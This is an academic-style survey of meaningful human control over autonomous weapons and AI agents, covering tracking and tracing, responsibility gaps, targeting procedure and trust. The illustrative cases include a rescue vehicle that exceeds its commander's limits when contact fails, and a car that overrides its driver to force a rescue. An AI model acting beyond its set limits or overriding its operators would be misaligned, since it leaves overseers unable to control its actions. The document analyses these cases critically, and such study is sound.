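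Reasons close to a behaviour are called proximal, and distant ones distal. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and nearer in time, and distal reasons take effect through them. A plan to drive home, for example, takes effect through dozens of small intentions to turn, brake or speed up. How proximal a reason is depends only on its place in this order, not on the length of the delay. An operator on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars may wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention to steer is still more proximal than the plan for the trip.

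The scale draws on the philosophy of action, in which Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Bratman and others used intentions and plans to explain what people do. One movement can have several such explanations. A car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because she plans to go home and wants to be well rested for work. A system can therefore follow one of a person's reasons but not another.

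Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this kind of failure in a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car followed the driver's proximal intentions well. It drove itself when he wanted it to, and it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not carry out that plan without him. It didn't pull over when he failed to respond to its warnings, and it didn't detect a lorry crossing the road. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. The same could be true of weapons. If the radar-hunting drone could recognise a surrender and break off its attack, it would do more by itself than it does now, but it would follow a law-abiding commander's reasons better.

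Reasons can also conflict, and for such cases they suggest a simple pair of rules:

1. The system responds to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, the system responds to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy insists on driving by hand in thick fog, and her car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see. It then swerves, because driving straight on would conflict with her own plan to get home safely. John sees the wreck but would rather go home than help. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and offer help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan.

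Under these rules, the criminal commander's weapon would not carry out her order, because the laws of war are more distal than her plan to gain an advantage. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an example. They say a different policy could give users more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

They are right to be cautious, because a distal reason isn't always a better one. Suppose a government has a policy of killing a minority and an operator wants to spare them. The policy is more distal than the operator's intention, so a weapon that put distal reasons first would override the operator. People can use the scale to list the reasons that bear on a weapon and to see who holds them, but not to decide which reasons should take priority.

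Another objection is that no machine understands reasons well enough to notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system includes people as well as devices, so the people can notice the conflicts. A legal adviser who has to approve the search area can make a targeting system respond to the law even if its software contains nothing about law. For the radar-hunting drone, people have to do all of this before the launch.

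### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

Suppose a commander orders a strike on a warehouse because she believes it is full of ammunition, when in fact families are sheltering there. Philosophers call her belief a motivating reason because it explains why she gives the order. They call the families' presence a normative reason because it counts against the strike whether or not she knows about it. If a weapon destroys the warehouse, its behavior matches her motivating reason but not the normative one.

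Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, pointed out in 2022 that the tracking condition doesn't specify which kind of reason a system must follow. The intentions and plans on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale are states of mind, which suggests motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the condition should be about normative reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain and take up his argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), adding that the distinction between motivating and normative reasons is independent of the scale, because proximal and distal reasons can each be of either kind.

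Veluwenkamp argues from the theories of responsibility on which the account of control is based. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, since she craves the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. If acting on such a reason were enough for control, she would have it, but she seems to lack it because she can't act on her good reasons for stopping. If the tracking condition gets its appeal from theories that explain cases like hers, it should also require a response to good reasons.

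On Veluwenkamp's reading, the criminal commander's weapon no longer meets the tracking condition. It does what she wants, but it doesn't respond to the strong reasons that the law and the civilians' lives give her not to attack.

Engineers cannot program a weapon with the correct moral reasons directly, because someone has to judge what those reasons are and may be mistaken. But the kind of reason that matters affects how the weapon should be tested. If motivating reasons matter, testers should compare the weapon's behaviour with what the commander wanted, and if normative reasons matter, with what she had good reason to do, given who was actually at the target. The warehouse strike would pass the first test and fail the second.

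Veluwenkamp sees a difficulty with his own proposal. According to some moral theories, good reasons are the same for everyone. For a utilitarian, the fact that an attack would cause needless deaths is as much a reason for the designer as for the operator. If a weapon responds to that fact, we can't tell from its response who controls it. But supporters of the original account wanted tracking to help identify who is responsible, by showing whose reasons the system responds to.

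He considers three ways out. Supporters could reject every theory on which all reasons are shared, but many people accept such theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on the theories of responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to good reasons and to the facts.

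This has the same awkward result already noted for the criminal commander, who is fully to blame for a weapon outside meaningful human control. Anyone who adopts this solution has to accept that meaningful human control requires more than what is needed to keep people responsible.

Baum and colleagues think tracking can still help assign responsibility, because many reasons apply to people through their roles. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but her position gives her a particular duty to protect her group's unpublished work. If the agent follows that duty, it is following a reason that is specifically hers. They accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

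Armed forces define roles carefully, so the reply suits them better than it suits most organisations. It may still not identify a single person. The legal duty to take precautions, for example, applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, which could include much of a headquarters' staff.

### Someone to answer for it, or an acceptable risk

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes four ways it can be missing. The military examples in the table are invented, except for the last, which comes from the paper.

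| Gap | What is missing | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly be blamed for a wrong | Two programs interact in a way that nobody could have predicted, and a strike kills civilians |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons and actions to one another | An operator can't tell a colleague why she approved a target, because the software's ranking is opaque |
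| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A minister can't answer parliament's questions because a contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil them | Soldiers know the law but use a weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors |

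Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps of this kind existed before learning machines, because large bureaucracies and companies also divide work until no individual is clearly to blame. They think the gaps matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, and because victims are less likely to be compensated.

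Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also use the tracking condition to find people whom an investigation might overlook. In 2018, an Uber test car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the legal process focused on the operator, who could have intervened. But the car was on the road because Uber wanted to test unfinished technology there and the state's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. They argue that Uber and the authorities therefore deserve some of the moral blame and owe the public an explanation. A similar inquiry into a mistaken drone strike would look beyond the person who launched the drone, for example to the ministry that wanted it in service early.

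In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps, cases where blame is appropriate but impossible to assign. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or somebody deserves it indirectly, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. They think the real problem is risk, and that people should build autonomous machines so that the level of risk is morally acceptable. They call a machine's failure to meet this standard a control gap.

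In Sparrow's example, an aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. On this view, the wrong begins when someone sends out a machine that is too likely to kill people who surrender, even if it never does, so a regulator can act before anyone dies. But Sparrow could reply that he objects to killings for which no one is to blame, because he thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. The disagreement is partly about whether such a death leaves something morally unresolved even when the risk was acceptable.

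There is some reason to think it does. Suppose two armies have weapons that are equally unlikely to kill civilians. In one army, a commander understands the weapon and will explain any death to the victim's family. In the other, no one can do this. Most people would rather live near the first army. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what has happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment towards those who wrong us.

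Later work has changed the terms of the dispute. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. They treat meaningful human control as only one of four ways to close such gaps, alongside making artificial agents into moral agents, engineering for safety, and using social control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

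The two aims often support the same measures, since a commander who understands a weapon and expects to answer for it will probably use it more carefully. They conflict when a very reliable weapon is too complex for anyone to understand, because someone who cares only about risk might accept it and someone who insists on tracing would not.

### How much responsiveness is enough

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent. This is more useful to engineers who want to improve a design than to a government deciding whether to allow a weapon, because the government has to answer yes or no.

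The theory of guidance control offers little help in deciding how reliably a weapon must respond to reasons, because the threshold for blaming a person can be much lower than the threshold for trusting a machine near civilians. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that recognises the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leads the person to act on them in at least some. That may be enough to make someone responsible, since a person who sometimes acts on good reasons could have done so this time. But it is far too weak a standard for a weapon, because it would permit a drone that recognised children in many cases and held its fire in some of them.

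The right threshold also depends on where people use the weapon. Suppose a weapon holds its fire in 19 out of 20 cases in which civilians are close to the target:

| Place | Targets | Targets with civilians nearby | Expected attacks despite civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Town | 1,000 | 400 | 20 |

The weapon is equally responsive in both places, but the expected number of attacks near civilians is 20 times higher in the town. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the weapon detects civilians equally well in both places, which probably understates the risk in the town.) A standard based only on the weapon's accuracy would therefore miss much of the risk.

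Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested a standard based on risk, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same can apply to robots, provided that people reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person. Their standard requires engineers to meet a strict tolerance level if they can, and otherwise to do the best they can.

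Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless accidents are acceptable, but they think this proposal comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users. Weapons raise a further problem, because "as good as possible" is a reasonable standard only if people need the machine in some form. The best robot that engineers can build may still be bad at recognising a surrender, and then a commander can choose not to use it.

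*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that Calvert and colleagues developed for scoring the tracing condition in automated driving. The method assesses how far each person involved with the car can exercise meaningful control, and produces a score for the system. Scores make designs easier to compare, but someone still has to choose a pass mark, and that choice depends on how much risk people should have to bear.

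### Turning the account into design requirements

Engineers can't build a system from the instruction to "track the relevant reasons". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to translate the two conditions into properties that designers can work on. The 13 authors, who include van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, brainstormed solutions, grouped the ideas into themes and arrived at four properties:

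1. People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system should operate, and it stays within them.
2. The humans and the AI agents have appropriate representations that are compatible with each other.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI agents do and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

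The idea behind the first property comes from the car industry. Manufacturers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which automated driving is supposed to work. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral part to the domain, so that it also covers where a system ought to operate, not only where it can. Their example is a hammer, which can injure someone as easily as it can drive in a nail, though only driving in the nail is acceptable.

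For the radar-hunting drone, a moral domain could fix two conditions of use, that the area has no civilians and that the search is short, instead of leaving them to each commander's judgement. A different problem arises under the second property, because the commander thinks of the target as an enemy air-defence vehicle, while the drone represents it only as a source of a certain signal. If a civilian radar emits a similar signal, the drone could attack it and kill people. Under the third property, the commander should not bear the whole blame if her superiors gave her no time to check the area.

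The properties are a sensible checklist, but there is no strong evidence that they work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate them with an automated car and with software that ranks job applicants, but they don't show that systems with these properties cause less harm. Neither example involves an enemy trying to deceive the system.

Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum designed an oversight framework specifically for autonomous weapons. It combines technical controls on the machine, controls on the people and procedures around it, and institutional oversight before, during and after deployment. For the radar-hunting drone, the gap is during deployment. Officers can check the search area before launch and investigators can examine the strike afterwards, but nobody can intervene in the two hours between. The framework's breadth is an advantage over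 approaches that look only at the operator. Calvert criticizes Kwik's framework for autonomous weapons as too narrow because it leaves out the influence of governments and society.

In more recent work, Baum and colleagues consider systems that take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. They propose that a person set out a "normative agenda" before an AI agent starts work. The agenda specifies the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should take into account and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

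Inspection matters because a series of actions can be wrong even if each one seems fine. In their example, an agent that manages a professor's diary declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full slot. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision, which the professor would never have wanted. A targeting system could similarly carry out a series of strikes that are each defensible but together destroy a neighbourhood.

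Baum and colleagues write about AI agents in general, and their method is harder to apply to weapons. The professor can apologise to her students and change the agenda, but a commander who changes the agenda after a mistaken strike cannot help the people it killed. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations first, which would help to the extent that the simulations resemble the battlefield. They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results, even without being at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. The victims' families could then question that person, who would not necessarily be to blame.

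### Questions for judging a targeting system

The eight questions below are this reference's own summary of the account and the disputes about it. They apply both to software that recommends targets and to weapons that choose targets after launch.

1. Whose reasons should the system follow, and whose take priority when they conflict? (Tracking)
2. Would the system behave differently if the morally important facts were different, for example if civilians arrived or the crew surrendered? (Tracking)
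3. Has anyone tested it in situations where the cues it relies on don't match the facts that matter, such as a civilian vehicle with a military-type signal? (Tracking)
4. If the reasons for an attack disappear after activation, can the system or a person stop the attack in time? (Tracking)
5. Has someone specified where, when and against what people may use the system, and what rate of error is acceptable there? (Tracking)
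6. Which individual understands what the system can and can't do, and also accepts answering for its effects? (Tracing)
7. Does that person have enough time, information and authority to prevent a wrongful attack, at the latest by refusing to activate the system? (Tracing)
8. Could that person explain a particular attack afterwards to the victims, a court or a parliament? (Tracing)

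## A human decision for each attack, or control through planning

The commander of the radar-hunting drone makes her last decision at launch, up to two hours before the drone strikes. Some writers think this decision isn't enough because she knows so little about the attack, and that a person has to judge each attack shortly before it happens. Others think people control weapons mainly by planning how to use them, so a decision to launch can be enough if the planning is good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control through planning, but with reservations.

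### The case for judging each attack

The legal scholar O'Connell argues that people should make "near-time" decisions about killing. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) proposes a treaty based on a similar principle, that every use of lethal force requires "an informed and considered human decision".

Asaro, a philosopher of technology, starts from what the laws of war require people to do. Under the principle of distinction, they must tell civilians from combatants and also judge whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, because civilians lose their protection while they do so. Red Cross guidelines, which Asaro summarises, set three tests for this. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A man who shoots a soldier to stop him murdering a neighbour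 would not meet the third test, because he is defending someone from an unlawful attack. To apply the tests, a person has to work out what other people are doing and why.

Asaro concludes that the law requires combatants to deliberate about the lives at stake, not just to achieve a result. An officer can pass this duty only to another responsible person, whom the officer must then supervise, and a machine isn't a responsible person. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise a soldier. He adds that remotely operated weapons already spare their operators much of the fear that leads to mistakes, without automating the decision to kill.

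Requiring human judgement can still conflict with saving lives when the machine only advises. A soldier who overrules a very accurate machine may often be wrong, and then requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. Asaro accepts this, since he would require human review even of a process that measurably outperforms people.

Asaro requires more than a human decision. The person making it needs enough time, training and information, and has to be accountable for the result. Someone who must rapidly approve a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton, and Asaro considers it irresponsible to design a system that makes people work this way.

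Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, tries to say which ways of dividing the work leave room for deliberation. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he founded with Asaro, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann in 2009. He adapted five levels of control from research on how people supervise machines:

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
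|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person's involvement | Unacceptable |

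Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one, which stress or time pressure easily disrupts. When people think fast, they settle on one interpretation and don't look for missing evidence. An operator who sees men loading rakes onto a truck may take the rakes for rifles, and one who sees a man firing a rifle may not look for the wolf that is hunting his goats. When software proposes a target, the operator is likely to accept it, which is called automation bias. A time limit makes this worse. A veto system also attacks unless somebody objects, and Sharkey thinks this default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

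The psychology is a good reason to give people time, but it doesn't clearly support drawing the line between a list of targets and a single proposed target. An operator with an hour to investigate one proposed target may deliberate better than an operator with two minutes to choose from a list of ten. Sharkey partly concedes this when he warns that people tend to accept the target at the top of a ranked list.

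### Respect for the people targeted

Asaro's argument depends on a reading of the law that others dispute. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks for a moral objection that would apply even to an accurate weapon. He accepts that some autonomous weapons could be accurate, because military objects are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defences.

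He borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. On this view, a soldier who asks whether someone is a legitimate target acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, it seems that no one has asked this question about the person or decided whether they should live or die.

Sparrow sees an obvious reply, which is that if the weapon is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know who is there either. When a soldier lays a landmine, it isn't yet determined whom it will kill. If officers can use these weapons and still respect their enemies, it is hard to see why they couldn't when using an autonomous weapon. Sparrow notes that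 the comparison may also make people more uneasy about missiles and mines, but he doesn't think it yields an absolute objection to autonomous weapons.

Sparrow therefore relies instead on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet most people think it is seriously wrong because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. Convention partly determines which acts express this contempt. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as a grave form of disrespect, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He admits that the argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

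One weakness is that customs change. If people stopped finding autonomous weapons degrading, Sparrow's objection would lose most of its force even though the weapons were the same. He can reply that the duty to respect an enemy's humanity does not depend on custom, but he still has to rely on custom to show that these weapons violate it. The argument also supports a ban better than it supports a rule about when a human must decide. An operator who glances at a screen and approves a strike satisfies such a rule, but hardly shows the target more respect than an officer who spent a week planning the attack.

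### The case for control through planning

Armed forces call the process by which they choose and attack targets the targeting cycle. NATO's doctrine divides it into six phases. For the radar-hunting drone, they might go as follows:

1. Objectives and guidance. The commander decides that enemy air defences must be out of action before an air raid, and sets limits on where and how her forces may attack.
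2. Target development. Analysts identify the vehicles that carry the defences' radars, and check that they are lawful targets.
3. Capabilities analysis. Staff compare the available weapons and estimate what each would do to the target and to any civilians.
4. Decision and assignment. The commander approves the targets and assigns units to attack them.
5. Mission planning and execution. The unit works out the details, checks the information again and launches the drone.
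6. Assessment. Staff find out what the attack did and use the results in the next round of planning.

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and calls the sequence the "kill chain". Asaro counts a weapon as autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. Defenders of control through planning think this test covers too little of the process.

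Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine who worked in Afghanistan as a forward air controller and artillery observer, makes the case for control through planning in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, published by NATO. He argues that international humanitarian law requires people to make decisions whose effects comply with it, but doesn't require any weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants or assess proportionality. A weapon that can't recognise civilians may therefore be lawful where people have good reason to expect none. In his view, the word "autonomous" encourages people to imagine the weapon as a soldier and demand a soldier's judgement from it.

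Roorda concludes that forces could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and humans still decided when and how to use each weapon. The United States standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" also allows this. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, similarly objects that people who talk of "fully autonomous" weapons ignore how armed forces plan and make decisions.

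Merel Ekelhof, another scholar of military targeting, argued in 2019 that the debate had focused too much on one operator and one weapon. In practice, control is spread over many people. A pilot may release a guided bomb above cloud, at coordinates that others chose and checked, without seeing the target. Asking whether this pilot exercises meaningful control leaves out most of the people whose judgement shaped the attack. *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, an infographic for diplomats, similarly sets out the human role at the strategic, operational and tactical levels.

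This describes military practice better than the image of a single person pressing a button. But staff following a well-designed procedure can still make a bad decision if they are rushed or their intelligence is out of date. Roorda also says that humans must decide in light of "the conditions ruling at the time". For the drone, both launch and impact matter, because the commander knows the conditions at launch but who is killed depends on the conditions at impact.

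The duty to take precautions makes the gap more serious, because nobody can call off the drone if the attack turns out to be unlawful. Roorda could answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that recalling the drone isn't feasible. But the duty also covers the choice of weapon, so the commander would need a good reason for choosing a weapon she can't recall over one she can.

### Command instead of control

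Some Australian researchers want to replace control with a concept that fits planning better. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) suggested that commanders write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system, setting out what it may do in a range of situations. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves.

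Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase for something broader. They start from mission command, a way of leading that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves them to decide how. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines this way too. Like Sparrow, they point out that close supervision is slow and that an enemy can jam the radio link.

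Their main example is a rescue. A soldier lies unconscious under fire and helicopters can't reach him, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and she picks the one with some cover. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When the vehicle starts raising dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because its overall instructions are to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander approves the detour once she hears of it.

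Most people would want the vehicle to carry on. An attack is different, because a weapon that loses contact can usually hold its fire, and waiting means a missed target instead of a dead soldier. If a weapon's reasoning led it to exceed the commander's limits in an unforeseen situation, as the vehicle's did, few people would call that human command. The safer rule for weapons would be to stop when they reach a limit and nobody answers.

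The example also uses limits that a machine can measure. A vehicle can calculate that a detour adds 7 per cent, but it is much harder for a weapon to detect that an attack has become disproportionate. Sparrow raises this problem for any weapon that is supposed to refer difficult cases to a human. To recognise that a case is morally difficult, the weapon would need the kind of judgement that the human is meant to provide.

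Hepworth and colleagues also claim that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people decide to deploy the system. That chain identifies who took part, but it's possible that none of them knew enough to be fairly held responsible for the result.

### Conditions that either side could accept

In 2015, two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed three conditions for meaningful human control. People should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They should have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to know that the attack is lawful. Designers should test the weapon, and armed forces should train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. Someone who presses a fire button by reflex fails the first condition, but the conditions don't require the decision to come just before the attack. A commander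 who launches the radar-hunting drone after careful study could meet all three.

Roff and Moyes set out four conditions in 2016: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, and accountability. The timing condition makes their account stricter, but how much stricter depends on what counts as timely. A state that relies on the targeting cycle could say that the launch decision was timely, while a critic could say that human action is timely only if it can still change what happens.

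The two sides of this debate agree more than they appear to. Hepworth and colleagues, citing Ekelhof and a 2020 study by Eklund, report that definitions of meaningful human control commonly include training and clear information, a way for a person to intervene, reliable and well-tested technology, and accountability. A defender of planning can accept all of these except intervention, because a person can't intervene in an attack after the weapon has gone out of reach.

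Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that set the required level of human control for each use of a weapon. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will do its task, and the "then" part prescribes one of five levels of control, adapted from Sharkey's. The rules might, for example, let a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, but require a person to select every target in a town. If the rules are too vague, a state could describe almost any operation as one that needs only light supervision.

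### When there is no time to judge

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that any of these conditions would preserve moral judgement. In her view, fast, automated targeting prevents it even when a person is present. Moral judgement takes time and requires people to hesitate, imagine the person being targeted and consider not attacking. A system that turns people into data and quickly presents them as targets discourages all of this. If she is right, adding an operator to the system may only make it look more legitimate.

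This counts against relying on a decision made near the time of the attack if it takes only a few seconds, and against relying on planning if staff use the same software to produce targets faster than anyone can consider them.

One reply is that her argument concerns pace and design, which people can change. A commander can limit how many targets staff approve in a day, require them to look for evidence against each one, and leave some targets alone if there is no time to check them. Another reply is that planners can make moral judgements in slow periods that an operator has no time to make in battle. A crew that must stop a missile within seconds can't deliberate, but people may have spent months deciding when the ship's defences are allowed to fire.

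Both replies work best where armed forces are willing to go slowly. Armed forces often automate targeting mainly for speed, and a commander who imposes a daily limit gives up some of that speed. The second reply also covers only the situations that planners thought of. Schwarz's argument gives good reason to require a state to show that its operators have time to refuse and sometimes do refuse, though it doesn't prove that fast targeting can never leave room for judgement.

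### Artillery crews, missiles and the two-hour search

Ordinary artillery is a difficult case for those who want a human judgement on each attack. The crew often can't see the people they fire at, and they can't call back a shell in flight. Sharkey's conditions include full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Applied strictly, they would rule out much artillery fire that most people regard as lawful. Sharkey could welcome that result, and Roff and Moyes ask how far existing practice, in which human control is already limited, should set the standard for the future. But a rule that excludes familiar weapons along with new ones can't explain what is special about autonomy.

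The difference seems to lie partly in time and partly in what the human decision leaves open. The times in this comparison are rough:

| Weapon | Time from the last human decision to the strike | What a person has chosen | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | A place | Who is there when it lands |
| Cruise missile fired from 1,000 km away | Over an hour | A place | Who is there when it arrives |
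| Radar-hunting drone | Up to two hours | A signal and an area of 100 square kilometres | Which vehicle, where, when and who is nearby |
| Landmine | Up to many years | A place | Who sets it off, and when |

The cruise missile may fly for longer than the drone searches before finding a target, so delay alone isn't decisive. The missile's planners can study one building and the people who use it, while the drone's planners have to consider every place in the area where a vehicle might switch on its radar.

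Delay still matters a great deal, because no plan can foresee everyone who enters the area. Suppose a commander has confirmed that a site is empty, and that civilians arrive there at random, on average once every ten hours (an invented rate), and stay. The chance that someone has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 1 in 600 after one minute and about 18 per cent after two hours. A planner can account for this risk when deciding whether to launch, but only a person or machine that looks at the site again can notice that civilians have arrived.

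Asaro and Sharkey would reject the drone because nobody considers the particular people it is about to kill. To satisfy Sharkey, it would have to show an operator the target area, wait while the operator deliberated, and obey an order to abort. Sparrow would probably grant that the drone can pick out air-defence radars, but would object that it can't recognise a crew that has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. He would also think that using it disrespects the crew.

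Under Roorda's argument, the launch would be permissible if the staff had good evidence that only military vehicles emit the signal and that civilians would stay away for two hours. Hepworth and colleagues would probably find the drone too simple to command in their sense, because it can't interpret a commander's intent or report back when the situation changes.

The main question is how long a human decision can continue to cover attacks, and how wide a class of targets it can cover. The ICRC treats limits on duration, area and type of target as ways to keep a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does. It considers the limit on type of target perhaps the most important, because its ethical concerns are greatest when weapons target people directly. It doesn't propose any figures.

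Defenders of planning can say that a decision covers an attack only while the facts behind it probably remain true, and only if the planners examined that kind of target. This rule leads to much the same conclusions about the drone as the tracking condition. It would not persuade Asaro, who thinks the people about to die are owed a human decision even if every fact in the plan is still correct.

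## Roff and Danks on why soldiers cannot trust an autonomous weapon

The people who plan an attack and the soldiers who fight near the weapon both need to know what to expect from it. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the kind of trust in an autonomous weapon that its proper use requires. Roff is the researcher who worked with Article 36, and David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, works in philosophy and psychology.

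Roff and Danks are concerned with when trust is justified. Soldiers may rely on a weapon without good grounds, for example because of automation bias, but if it then behaves well, they have only been lucky.

The argument is about weapons more capable than the radar-hunting drone. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, Roff and Danks describe machines that select and attack targets by themselves, recognise when the situation has changed, and make plans that go beyond their immediate goal. They thought such machines probably didn't exist yet but would soon.

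### Two kinds of trust

Predictability-based trust depends on knowing what something will do. A soldier trusts her rifle because it fires when she pulls the trigger and she knows roughly how often it jams. She doesn't need to know much about why it works, and any explanation would be purely mechanical. But this trust only extends to familiar conditions. If she has never fired the rifle in extreme cold, her experience is little help in predicting whether it will work there.

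Interpersonal trust rests on knowing the values, beliefs and dispositions that lead someone to act. A soldier searching a building may be unable to predict which door her partner will take. She may still trust him because she knows his desire to protect the squad and his behavior under fire, so she expects him to act sensibly if the plan fails. Soldiers need this kind of trust in one another because battle conditions change quickly and training cannot cover them all.

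Roff and Danks's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Soldiers can use ordinary equipment on the basis of predictability-based trust alone.
2. A weapon that adapts its plans to new situations is not predictable enough for this kind of trust in the changing conditions of war.
3. Soldiers trust comrades whose exact behaviour they can't predict because they understand why those comrades act. To trust the weapon, they would need a similar understanding of it.
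4. The ways in which armed forces now acquire weapons, train with them and deploy them do not give soldiers this understanding.
5. Soldiers therefore have no route to trusting the weapon.

Step 4 describes current practice, so the conclusion could change if armed forces worked differently. Step 3 is more open to challenge. It assumes that a soldier who can't predict a weapon has to understand it herself, and leaves out the possibility that she could depend on other people who do.

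Roff and Danks speak of a weapon's values and beliefs, but they deny that these machines have human beliefs or desires. They call the machines neither mere tools nor moral agents. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation, people need to know what it prioritises and what actions are available to it. For a weapon, that might include how much risk to bystanders its software allows in order to destroy a target, which a soldier could learn without supposing that the weapon cares about anyone.

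### Why more autonomy can mean less trust

How predictable a machine is depends partly on who is predicting it. Danks imagines someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. An engineer with a copy of the software and all the sensor readings might be able to predict both, but this doesn't help the person who sent the robot in.

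Armed forces want autonomy so that a weapon can handle situations for which nobody has given it instructions. The more such situations it can handle, the less soldiers can predict what it will do. The extra capability doesn't help them understand why it acts as it does, so they lose trust based on prediction without gaining trust based on understanding. Roff and Danks therefore conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. With people, autonomy and trust often increase together, because officers give a soldier more independence as they get to know him.

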